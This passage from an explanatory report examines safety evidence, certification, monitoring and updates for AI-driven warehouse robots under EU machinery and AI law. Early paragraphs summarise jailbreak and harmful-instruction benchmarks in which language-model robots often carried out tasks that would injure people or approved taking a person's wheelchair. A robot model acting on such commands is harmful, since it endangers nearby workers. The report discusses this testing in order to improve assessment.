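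A model that resists dangerous requests may still cause harm when it carries out tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks in Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred dangerous requests disguised as normal ones. But *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six models, including Argon, on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, and the models generally had high rates of harm when they carried out the tasks. The 99.5% is also no evidence about the robot at Mercedes-Benz, because a different model controlled its arms.

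*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) gave thirteen purpose-built robot models an image and an instruction that, if followed, would injure somebody or cause a fire, an electrical accident, water damage or a fall. The models rarely kept the robot still. This is worrying, but the test counts almost any movement as unsafe, including pulling the arm away from a person's hand. It also uses only the first image, so it can't show whether a model would have stopped later.

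In 2025, researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University tested robots driven by language models. Lindahl (2025) reports that every model failed and that most approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

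A certifier could use such benchmarks to reject a model, but should be wary of using them to approve one. Published instructions can end up in the training data, and a model that refuses all of them may still follow a new one. The benchmarks are, however, quick to repeat after an update. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes the software behind RoboHarm, reports that testing each additional model on a real robot took three to eight hours.

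Huang also tested a remedy in which a separate decision model reviews the task, each action and each irreversible step. This reduced harm for all six models and added little delay. Because the reviewer is also a learned model, it could supplement the warehouse robot's speed limit and scanner but not replace them.

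## Assembling the evidence and having it judged

By the end of testing, the maker of the warehouse robot has image counts, miss rates, simulated collisions and braking distances. A safety case connects these results, which are not enough on their own, to the decision about whether the robot may drive among staff. It breaks one claim about the robot into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support or refute it.

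### A safety case for the person detector

Suppose the maker chooses the design in which a laser scanner stops the robot and the learned detector can add stops but never cancel one. The detector protects people the scanner cannot detect, such as someone leaning out from a ladder above the scanner's plane. The top claim is that in this warehouse, at speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot fails to stop for at most one approaching person in ten million. At ten approaches per hour, this equals the maximum failure rate allowed for performance level d.

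The argument multiplies two rates. If the scanner cannot register one approaching person in 20,000, and the detector misses one in 1,000 of those people, the robot fails to stop for

1/20,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000,000

of all approaching people. This uses half the allowance and leaves the other half for faults in the scanner, computer and brakes. Four sub-claims support the calculation, here with invented evidence.

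| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the scanner fails to register at most one approaching person in 20,000 | Ceiling cameras film 60,000 approaches over 250 days, including three people the scanner could not register | Staff go on working in the same way |
| Data: the images cover the people the scanner cannot register | Image counts for each posture and height, label checks, a record of each file's origin | The hazard list includes every such posture |
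| Model: the detector misses at most one in 1,000 of these people | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss | Staged approaches resemble real ones |
| Integration: every detection leads to a stop in time | The longest measured delay, and braking tests with the heaviest load on a dusty floor | Brakes and floor stay as they were in the tests |

A sceptical assessor would first ask who took part in the staged approaches. If they were ordinary people walking down an aisle, the result is weak evidence about somebody leaning from a ladder, who looks unusual to a camera too. If the detector misses one in ten people in that position, the robot fails to stop for one in 200,000 of them, which is 50 times the allowance.

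Even with ladders in every trial, the number of participants matters. If 30 people each did 100 approaches and the correlation between one person's trials is 0.2, the 3,000 trials provide as much evidence as about 144 independent ones. That is enough to show only that the miss rate is below about one in 48.

The exposure claim is also weak, because it depends on three people. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 7,700. The robot would then exceed its limit even if the detector performed as claimed and no hardware failed. The assessor would also ask whether dust could blind the scanner and the camera together, since the multiplication would then no longer be valid.

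The six British regulatory and assurance bodies that met in Manchester expect a case to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the bodies also want evidence about foreseeable misuse by operators, and proof that people can intervene. For the warehouse robot, the case would have to explain what happens when the camera lens is dirty, the detector's program crashes, or a supervisor switches the detector off to save time.

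This safety case fails as it stands, but the best repair may be for the maker to keep the robot out of any aisle where somebody is using a ladder, rather than to change the model. Far fewer people would then depend on the detector alone.

### Frameworks for building the argument

AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned components, covers the detector in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the maker produces evidence and a written argument that the evidence is adequate. AMLAS starts from the safety requirements that engineers have allocated to the model, so using it cannot reveal that they overlooked people on ladders. York's companion method for complete autonomous systems, SACE, starts earlier, with the operating context and the hazardous scenarios that can arise in it. It also requires an argument about what the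 robot does after leaving that context, for example if somebody sends it into the yard.

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* presents it as a way to build safety cases for self-driving vehicles, for use in certification or self-assessment. Its distinctive feature is a long set of prompts about hazards and common mistakes, which the maker must either address or give a reason for not addressing. The maker must also define indicators that would show, once the product is in use, that a claim in the safety case was wrong. In the example, one indicator could be the number of people on ladders whom the scanner fails to detect each month.

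ISO/PAS 8800 concerns AI in series-production road vehicles. It addresses three sources of dangerous behaviour: insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors (ISO, 2024). A detector that overlooks a crouching worker produces an insufficient output, even though its software runs as designed. A faulty script that shifts every label is a systematic error, and a memory fault that alters one of the model's numbers is a random hardware error. A maker who only counts misses on test images could overlook the memory fault. The specification also considers AI outside the vehicle that affects the vehicle's safety. For a warehouse robot, the equivalent could be AI on a server that directs the fleet.

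The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's learning assurance process extends the traditional V-shaped process for software, which runs from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The extended version is W-shaped because developers verify the trained model, convert it for the aircraft's computer, and then verify it again. This second check would be very useful for robots, since makers often compress a detector to make it run faster. As part of the process, developers also justify how far performance on test data will carry over to new data from the stated operating conditions.

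A robot maker could sensibly use SACE for the complete robot and AMLAS for the detector, and add UL 4600's indicators and aviation's second verification. These frameworks help an assessor find gaps in an argument, but none of them sets how many people a detector may miss, so that limit has to come from elsewhere.

### Certifying a product, a process or an organisation

A product certificate for the detector would state that a particular version meets certain requirements under certain conditions. A process certificate would state that the maker developed it by a defined procedure, for example with two labellers per image and separate test data. A certificate for the organisation would state that the company has the staff, responsibilities and records to work this way consistently. An organisation can keep its certificate through many versions of the detector, so this type appeals to makers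 who update often, but of the three it is the weakest evidence about the robot in the aisle.

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal with effect from 14 October 2026. Companies can therefore use it to demonstrate that they meet Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system.

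Meeting the standard does not show that a given robot is safe. In the October 2025 draft, quality means "compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" of the AI Act that apply to providers. The draft contains clauses on design, suppliers, changes, monitoring and serious incidents, but those on verification, validation and data management together take up less than two pages. The standard applies to every sector, so it sets no limit on how often a person detector may miss someone and includes no braking test. A maker could follow a careful procedure for setting limits, record every step and still set the limit too high.

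A good quality system makes other evidence more believable. If the maker records every test run, an assessor can see whether the 3,000 approaches without a miss were the only trial or the best of several. But the assessor still has to examine the trial itself.

For machinery, such rules will come only with the delegated acts due by August 2028, so a robot maker who adopts EN 18286 now is mostly preparing for later requirements.

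### Two private schemes

UL Solutions certifies the safety of AI-based products, including AI-driven robots, under UL 3115. The company calls this the industry's first AI product safety certification that applies across sectors. The assessment covers technical, ethical and governance questions. UL Solutions evaluates conventional safety functions separately, against levels such as performance level d, so a UL 3115 certificate isn't evidence that a robot's stop function has reached that level. UL Solutions also sells advice and readiness checks before formal reviews, so buyers have reason to ask whether the same people advised the maker and judged the result.

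TÜV Austria's audit catalogue has grown considerably since its first edition in 2021. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The central test requires the maker to define the application domain statistically, set minimum performance requirements according to the risk, and pass a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The auditors also examine the development team's competence and the arrangements for monitoring the system later.

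This is a better basis for certification than a checklist of documents because a system can clearly fail it. But it works only for failure rates that a realistic test can measure, such as one miss in 1,000. The scheme could therefore support the detector's part in the safety case above, but it could not justify removing the scanner.

TÜV Austria has audited several AI systems already in production. Schweighofer and colleagues list the recurring mistakes: test data leaking into training, inadequate definitions of the application domain, neglected biases, and no controls for data that drifts over time. A poor domain definition is especially damaging in this scheme because all the statistics depend on it. If the maker writes only "warehouse aisles", nobody can tell whether a sample should include ladders, night shifts or visitors.

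A certificate under either scheme is voluntary and cannot replace the notified body's assessment where EU law requires one.

### What a notified body does in a type examination

For a type examination, the manufacturer applies to one notified body and submits the technical documentation. The EU's general text for the procedure, reproduced in nlfnorm.cz's *Module B*, lets the body either examine a complete sample of the product or review the design documents and run tests on samples of essential parts. The body then issues a certificate or gives its reasons for refusing.

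The warehouse robot's assessors need the exact version of the detector the maker will sell, running on the robot's own computer, because documents alone would not let them try scenes the maker did not choose. They also need a sample of the original images and labels, the record of every test run, and the risk assessment that explains why the robot needs the detector.

The examination covers only the built-in learned safety system. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the agreed guidance from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, confirms this but doesn't define where such a system ends. An assessor who stopped at the detector's output would miss the braking tests, which the integration claim depends on. It would be better to follow the safety function until the robot has stopped.

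A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years from its date of issue. Bodies can issue certificates before the Machinery Regulation applies, but makers can use them only from 20 January 2027. A certificate dated 20 July 2026 would therefore be usable for at most four and a half years.

Notified bodies' access to data and models is less certain than it was before machinery moved to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 would have given notified bodies assessing machinery full access to training and test data where they needed it for their work, and access to the model as a last resort. The Machinery Regulation requires a description of the data and the development process for autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, but a description can omit the images an assessor would question. The European Union's list of the parts of the AI Act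 that the delegated acts must reflect does not include the article on these access rights. Until the law is clearer, a notified body should make access a condition of its contract.

### Whether there are enough competent bodies

At least two large testing companies can assess products under the Machinery Regulation. TÜV SÜD announced that it was the first notified body listed for the regulation, and Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as 'Notified Body'* (2025) reported the recognition of a second in April 2025. The Commission's NANDO database lists all such bodies, but their total would be misleading because a body may be competent for presses or vehicle lifts and not for learned safety functions. Neither the minutes of the Commission expert group's April 2026 meeting nor the notified bodies' own guidance from May gives the number of bodies designated for the two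 machine-learning entries. It is therefore still unclear, only weeks before the rules apply, whether there are enough.

The bodies still coordinate through groups organised around conventional machines. Their February 2026 address list has 13 specialist groups, on subjects such as woodworking machinery, refuse collection vehicles and safety components. None is devoted to machine learning, although a temporary working group wrote the guidance on the two entries.

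That 2025 guidance would have required machinery bodies that assess learned safety functions to meet the AI Act's rules on independence and competence, including having staff who understand AI and data. The legal basis for this requirement largely disappeared when machinery later moved to Section B, though the bodies must still meet the Machinery Regulation's general competence rules. The AI Act now has designation codes for specific technologies, including one for AI that processes images and video. A body that wants to assess medical robots under the Act must state which codes it covers, but a machinery body has no equivalent code for a camera-based person detector.

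An assessor's competence matters more for a learned detector than for a press or a saw, because assessors have no agreed test for learned detectors. IBF Solutions expects the first list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation before the end of 2026, but the list will consist mostly of standards already cited under the old directive. Two competent bodies could therefore examine the same detector and reach different decisions. If one has a reputation for asking fewer questions, makers have an incentive to choose it.

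Team-NB, an association of medical device assessors, has warned the Commission that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members would benefit from easier designation, but their experience is relevant because they went through a similar process when the EU introduced its current medical device laws.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

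The most serious objection to safety cases is that makers write them to win approval. A maker with 500 finished robots in storage needs the case to conclude that they are safe. If the detector misses somebody in a trial, the maker may be tempted to decide that the person moved unrealistically and remove the trial from the results. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

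In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. The maker of a robot with a year of accident-free trials could easily make the same assumption.

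One remedy is to write down the reasons each claim might be false, which specialists call defeaters, and to treat the claim as unsupported until evidence has dealt with them. For the detector, "all 30 test participants wore bright clothing" would be a defeater, and the maker would need more trials to remove it. Another remedy is to start the safety case early, as the British regulators want, while the maker can still change the design cheaply.

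Setting the limit before testing also helps, but only if the maker can't keep trying. Suppose an inadequate detector has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck. If the maker submits 20 inadequate versions, each to a fresh test with the same chance of error, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The assessor therefore needs to know about the failed attempts, and should demand stronger evidence after each one.

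Independent review is the usual safeguard, but its record is mixed. Haddon-Cave criticised the defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, for endorsing the work without checking it properly. TÜV Austria's audits are more encouraging. They found leaked test data and poor domain definitions in systems whose developers presumably thought they were ready. These findings are evidence that audits can catch mistakes, but they come from a company that sells audits and do not show that audited systems cause fewer accidents.

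Abeywickrama and colleagues expect reference safety cases, which are ready-made templates, to make the work more efficient and spread good practice. A template can help a small maker remember to consider dirty lenses and crashed software, but it also makes it easy to produce a convincing document without thinking much about the particular warehouse.

It is hard to measure how well these remedies work, because serious accidents are rare and companies seldom publish their safety cases. A more practical test would be to plant errors in a safety case, such as a leaked test set or a missing hazard, and count how many of them assessors find with and without a list of defeaters.

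## Monitoring, updates and renewed assessment after deployment

A notified body judges the warehouse robot as it was during the examination, but the robot may work for ten years. Suppose it goes into service in February 2027. By the following winter, the warehouse has new lamps and taller shelves, and temporary staff are working in dark jackets. A mechanic has replaced a camera and mounted it two degrees out of alignment, so the robot misjudges the position of a person 4 metres away by 14 centimetres. The brakes have worn. The manufacturer has also sent out three new sets of weights, the numbers that determine how the person detector behaves.

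The maker knows about the new weights, but it will learn about the jackets and the crooked camera only if somebody reports them or the robot has equipment that can detect such changes.

### Noticing unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a working system for signs that its model has become unreliable. One common design looks for unfamiliar inputs. Before the detector decides whether an image contains a person, it converts the image into a list of numbers called features. The maker records the features of many ordinary images and calculates their averages and typical spread. In service, the monitor measures how far each new image lies from the average and slows the robot if the distance exceeds a threshold. With a single feature that averages 40 and has a spread of 5, a value of 60 is four spreads away. With several features, the usual measure is

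D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z contains the new features, μ contains their averages and Σ describes how much they vary, separately and together.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can raise false alarms and miss real dangers. A row of new posters could trigger the alarm all day. A worker in a dark jacket in a dim corner could produce almost the same features as an empty aisle, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

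Other monitors estimate the model's uncertainty. The maker can train five versions of the detector and compare their outputs. If they give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 that a person is present, they disagree, and the robot should slow down. But versions trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes. If all five give a probability of 0.02 while somebody kneels behind a cart, the monitor again does not raise an alarm.

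### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to derive a threshold from data, with a known error rate. Suppose the robot estimates people's distance from its camera images, and the maker wants a safety margin that is large enough at least 90% of the time. The maker records n people at known distances, calculates by how much the camera overestimated each distance, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the k-th error in this order, where

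k = ⌈(n + 1) · (1 − α)⌉.

Here α is the permitted share of errors above the margin, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 people and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors are 24, 31 and 45 centimetres, the 18th smallest is 31 centimetres. The robot then treats a person it estimates to be 2 metres away as being 1.69 metres away.

The rule works because the next person's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it falls within the first 18 with probability at least 18/20. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

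However, the new case must be so similar to the calibration cases that shuffling them all together would make no difference. A new lamp or a crooked camera violates this assumption. If dark jackets make the camera's errors larger, the 31 centimetres may be enough for only 60% of people, and the calculation would not detect the problem. The 90% is also an average, so if 5% of people crouch, the margin could be too small for all of them and still be large enough for more than 90% of people overall.

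Gibbs and Candès proposed a partial remedy in 2021. Their method widens the margin after each error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each one that does not, so that over time the margin covers the intended share of errors. The robot would need the true distance soon after each estimate, perhaps from its laser scanner. People it met before the margin had adjusted would have less protection than intended.

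### Missed failures and false alarms

A maker who uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for a failure alarm can limit false alarms by calibrating on successful runs, or limit missed failures by calibrating on recorded failures. Limiting missed failures matters more for safety, but somebody must first record enough failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2022 that about 1/ε recorded failures are enough to limit the share of missed ones to ε. In their tests on a driver warning system and on robotic grasping, the share of missed failures stayed within the limit and there were few false alarms.

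For the warehouse robot, this still requires a lot of data. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the monitor can overlook at most one in 10,000 of those misses to bring the combined rate down to one in ten million. Showing this takes about 10,000 recorded misses. At one miss per 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots would need six weeks to collect them, and a retrained detector would probably miss different people.

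False alarms also add up quickly. A monitor that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 would raise 108 false alarms per hour at 30 images per second. Calibrating the monitor on whole runs is better than calibrating it on single images, because neighbouring images are too similar to count as separate cases.

Researchers have also built monitors for the models that control robot arms. In 2024, Agia, Sinha and colleagues combined two monitors. One checks whether successive planned movements are consistent, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing, since a robot can move smoothly while doing the wrong thing. Together, they detected 18% more failures than either alone. In 2025, Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a failure detector on the internal features of vision-language-action models and tested it on tasks it had not been trained on.

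These experiments mostly count failed tasks, such as dropped objects. A monitor that catches most of these failures would be useful on the picking model. But a warning a second after the arm starts to go wrong may be too late for someone standing beside it, and the miss rates in these results are all far too high for a stop function, so the independent guard has to stay in place.

### When a change is a substantial modification

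The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. To qualify, the change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, except private individuals who modify a machine for their own use.

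The table applies this definition to four changes to the warehouse robot.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fixes a bug that crashes the detector's program | No, because it is planned maintenance and adds no risk | Log the new version, and tell the notified body if the fix may affect conformity |
| The maker installs retrained weights | No, if the maker planned such updates | Get the notified body's approval if the weights may affect conformity |
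| The owner has the robot hand boxes to packers, which requires contact sensors connected to the stop | Yes, if the maker did not foresee this task | The owner must have the robot assessed as if it were the manufacturer |
| The detector retrains itself on site every night | Probably not, because the maker designed it to | Prevent any change that could lead to a hazardous situation |

The definition suits mechanical changes better than software changes. For example, a detector might start to miss kneeling workers after the owner retrains it on the owner's own images without the maker's knowledge. This change is substantial if the remedy is an extra scanner connected to the stop. But if the owner can fix the problem by reinstalling the old weights, no added guard is needed, so the change is not substantial on a literal reading, even though it endangered the same people.

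The picking model raises a different problem because the owner can give it a new task in a sentence. Telling the robot to open boxes with a knife creates a serious hazard without altering any software, so it is doubtful whether this counts as a modification. The maker therefore has to treat such instructions as foreseeable misuse and design the robot to block them before it is sold.

For retrained weights, the rules on certificates matter more than the definition of substantial modification. The maker must inform the notified body of every change to the approved design that may affect conformity, and the body must approve the change in an addition to the certificate. New weights for a person detector are clearly such a change. The regulation does not specify whether robots already in service may receive the weights before the body has approved them. One of the groups drafting the Commission's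 guide is working on substantial modification, but according to IBF Solutions, none of the four chapters endorsed in November covers it.

The maker must also have the certificate renewed before it expires after five years. If neither the design nor the state of the art has changed, the notified body renews it without new tests. The documents for this simplified review don't include accident reports or monitoring data, so the notified body could renew the certificate of an unchanged robot without learning how much the warehouses where it works have changed. If the notified body withdraws a certificate, the maker must stop selling the robot, but this does not automatically take robots already in use out of service.

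### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Machinery law already requires some records, and the delegated acts due by August 2028 must add duties like the AI Act's. The table compares the two sets of duties, using the AI Act's deadlines as adopted in 2024.

| Subject | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software and interventions | A log that remains available for five years after each upload of safety software | Automatic logs of relevant events throughout the system's lifetime |
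| Safety-related decisions | One year of data, for self-evolving systems | At least six months of logs |
| Monitoring after sale | Sample tests where the risk justifies them, and a complaints register "if necessary" | A system and a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data |
| Accidents | Immediate notice to authorities if the maker has reason to believe the robot breaks the rules and presents a risk | A report on any serious incident within 15 days, or 10 days for a death |

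The AI Act's rules on reporting accidents suit learned systems better than those in machinery law, which don't require a maker to report an injury if it sincerely believes the robot meets the requirements. The duty under the AI Act depends on the harm and on a likely causal link to the AI system, so a maker's mistaken belief that its robot complies is less likely to prevent a report.

The logs required by machinery law serve only to show conformity when an authority asks for them, so this provision gives an injured worker no right to them. The decision log is compulsory only for self-evolving systems, so the dispute over whether frozen models count as self-evolving also affects whether they must have one.

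The law does not specify what a decision log must contain. If the robot saves 200 bytes about detections, distances and speed for each of 30 images per second, it produces about 190 gigabytes per year. Compressed video from one camera could easily take more than 15 terabytes per year. Keeping images only from the seconds around a stop, as makers will be tempted to do, can leave out cases where the detector misses a person and so doesn't trigger a stop. The log should therefore also keep images whenever the laser scanner registers something that the detector does not.

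The AI Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Union removed this requirement in July 2026 to give makers more flexibility, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A robot maker could use the template to prepare for the machinery rules. For the warehouse robot, a good plan would include a threshold for each action, such as restoring the old weights if near misses double within a week.

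### When updates outrun the evidence

If the detector alone has to meet performance level d, each new set of weights needs another 3 million robot-hours without a miss, which would take a fleet of 1,000 robots 125 days. With monthly updates, the fleet collects only 720,000 hours for each version. At ten approaches per hour, that is enough to show that the detector misses fewer than about one in 2.4 million approaches, which is four times the allowed rate. The maker would need more than 4,000 robots to collect 3 million hours within a month. Staff would also be relying on the new weights before the evidence was complete, unless the weights ran in the background without controlling anything.

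One remedy is to approve changes in advance. Since 2022, US law has allowed makers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the maker will develop and test them. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. A similar plan for the warehouse robot could allow more training images from the same cameras, set a maximum miss rate for each posture and exclude new camera types.

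The EU's rules for type examination have no such exception, so every change that may affect conformity needs approval. Makers who update often may prefer full quality assurance, in which the notified body assesses and monitors the maker's system for designing and testing the robot. Advance approval removes the wait for a decision but produces no evidence. The plan must still specify an adequate test, and no monthly test can demonstrate a miss rate as low as one in ten million.

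Regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything that worked before, are much faster. Suppose the maker has stored images from 30 million approaches, each lasting ten seconds. A hundred processors that each handle 1,000 images per second could run the new weights on all the images in 25 hours. The maker can then inspect every case in which the new detector misses a person the old one found, though the recordings cover only what the old robot encountered.

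Futurium's *Europe's robotics frontier*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform by a public affairs specialist, goes further by proposing that makers be required to validate every update on a certified digital twin, a detailed simulation of the robot, before installing it. The robot would also need a licence that depends on continuous performance data from service. Testing on the twin could catch many bad updates at little expense, and unlike recordings, the twin can show how people and the robot react to each other. But someone would have to keep it accurate as brakes wear and shelves move, and the post doesn't explain how. The twin would also be no better than other simulators for proving that misses are extremely rare.

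The maker can also install an update on a few robots first. Ten robots make about 16,800 approaches in a week. If they miss nobody, the miss rate is probably below one in 5,600. A limited release would catch a badly broken update before it reached the other 990 robots, but it would not catch one whose miss rate was ten times the limit.

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose dynamic certification, in which the certifier starts with a narrow set of permitted uses and contexts and revises it as evidence comes in. The certifier might first allow the warehouse robot to travel only in aisles without ladders, at up to half a metre per second, then raise the speed limit after six months and lower it again if near misses increase. This fits learned systems well because their failure rates depend on where they operate. It would require the notified body to monitor the robot continuously, whereas a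 type examination ends with a certificate.

Relying less on the detector is better than any of these remedies, none of which replaces the missing robot-hours. In the design where a laser scanner provides the basic protection, 3,000 independent staged approaches are enough for each new set of weights. At two minutes each, they take 100 hours, or just over a day with four robots, which would make monthly updates realistic. Advance approval, regression tests and a limited release would then be sensible additions.

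### Protecting the update channel

Anyone who can update a robot's weights can also install unsafe ones. For example, an attacker who took over the maker's update server could disable the person detector on all 1,000 robots in one night. Ordinary safety calculations do not cover such an attack because they are based on accidental failures.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. The flaw let an attacker within radio range take full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

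The Machinery Regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software against accidental and intentional corruption. The robot must be able to show which safety software it is running and must collect evidence of any change to it. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. In practice, the robot should install only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, and only while it is parked. The scanner's stop circuit should have no remote connection.

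A product certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to conform to these requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The planned standard EN 50742 should eventually provide another route to this presumption. IBF Solutions reports that the standard has reached the final draft.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, adds rules for most products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027 and include providing security updates, normally for at least five years. The Commission published guidance on the act in July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

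Machinery makers will have to meet the cybersecurity requirements of the Machinery Regulation almost 11 months before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. Despite requests in many position papers to postpone the earlier date, the European Commission told its machinery experts in April 2026 that it foresaw no delay.

Makers have to release security updates faster than they can gather new safety evidence. If attackers can exploit the program that decodes camera images, the maker cannot wait 125 days to replace it. The maker can avoid this delay by releasing security fixes separately from new weights, which the Cyber Resilience Act requires where technically feasible. After a fix that leaves the weights unchanged, the maker can run a million stored images through the old and new software and check that every output is identical. If so, most of the earlier evidence still applies. The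 maker must also check the response time, because a slower decoder would lengthen the robot's stopping distance.

### What accident records show

Few public records describe accidents with AI-enabled robots, and some establish more than others. Yang and colleagues list three cases. In one, from July 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid lost control during testing and damaged equipment. Reports attributed this to a malfunction, which could have been in a learned model, ordinary software or the hardware.

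In the second case, Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure AI, alleges in a lawsuit that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Figure AI rejected the claims when he filed the suit. Even if the allegation is correct, it describes what the robots could do, not a recorded injury.

The third case has the best evidence but involves a car. In San Francisco in October 2023, a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the street because its software misclassified the collision and the car started to pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise paid a multi-million-dollar settlement, which does not prove the cause, but an engineering review it commissioned also identified this error. The case is relevant to robots because the danger came from what the vehicle did after the first impact, which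 a test that ends at contact would miss.

General accident statistics cover more cases in less detail. Layne counted 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and the period ended before vision-language-action models existed.

EU member states had to supply data on machinery accidents by July 2025, but nine had still not done so in November, according to *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, a summary by CECE, the construction equipment industry's association. A contractor is analysing the data for the European Commission and has found them inconsistent and not detailed enough. The study focuses on accidents at work because the structure of the European Injury Database, which also covers other accidents, was incompatible. Both industry and member states want to know whether the machine was at fault in each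 accident.

These records can't show how dangerous AI-enabled robots are. Five injuries would be alarming in 100,000 hours of fleet operation and much less so in 50 million, but nobody publishes the hours. The records also don't include which version of a model was running, so nobody can tell whether an update made the robots safer or more dangerous. They omit near misses with people, and accidents that an independent scanner prevented after the learned detector failed.

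## Turning research into test methods and standards

Accident records would be far more useful if makers reported operating hours and model versions in a common format, which a standard should define. Researchers have already measured braking distances, contact forces and how often detection systems miss people. An assessor can rely on such measurements only if other laboratories can repeat them and a standards committee has turned them into a test.

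### From one laboratory to a full standard

A test method must be precise enough for someone who didn't develop it to know exactly what to do. According to ISO, each test method for personal care robots in ISO/TR 23482-1 consists of a principle, the apparatus, a procedure and pass/fail criteria. A first attempt at a method for testing the warehouse robot's person detector might be to move a dummy towards the robot in dim light and record the distance at which the detector first reports a person.

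"Dim" is too vague for this purpose. Suppose repeated runs in one laboratory vary with a standard deviation s_r of 0.1 metres. The averages of different laboratories vary with a standard deviation s_L of 0.4 metres, because each uses its own lamps and dummy. Single results from different laboratories then have a standard deviation of

s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²) = √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41 metres.

About one time in 20, two laboratories testing the same robot would get results that differ by more than 1.1 metres. If the minimum were 4 metres, a robot that passed with 4.5 metres in one laboratory could easily fail in another, and an assessor could not defend either result. Makers would also soon learn which laboratory's lighting gives the best results. More runs in the same laboratory would hardly help, because they reduce only s_r, the variation within a laboratory. If the instructions fixed the light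 level, the dummy's clothing and the camera height, s_L, the variation between laboratories, might fall to 0.1 metres. Two laboratories would then differ by more than about 0.4 metres only one time in 20. Researchers find such weaknesses by sending the same robot and dummy to several laboratories.

The quickest way to publish a method in Europe is through a workshop agreement, which is written by a temporary group that anyone with an interest can join. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024) describes these agreements as possible starting points for technical committees' work. CEN reviews each agreement after three years and decides after six whether to withdraw it, but a committee can convert it into a technical specification or a full standard at any time. A full standard takes longer because national standards bodies have to comment and vote.

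The table gives some examples of how long the steps take. The comparison between laboratories is invented.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory method | Test protocols from the EU project COVR | About 3 years |
| Comparison between laboratories | One robot spends a month in each of six laboratories | 6 months, plus analysis |
| Workshop agreement | COVR's agreement on safety testing | 10 months from call to publication |
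| Publicly available specification | ISO/PAS 5672, on measuring contact forces | About 3 years |
| Full standard | Revision of ISO 13482, on service robots | Nearly 5 years by autumn 2026, and still unpublished |

Workshop agreements can also take longer. One on job profiles for AI professionals started in May 2025, and its draft was open for comment until April 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Draft CWA for comment* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *A new CEN Workshop Agreement to support AI skills and professionalism* (2026) announced the agreement's publication that September. For the revision of ISO 13482, CEN's *Robotics* (2024) lists project approval in November 2021 and the end of voting on the draft in November 2024.

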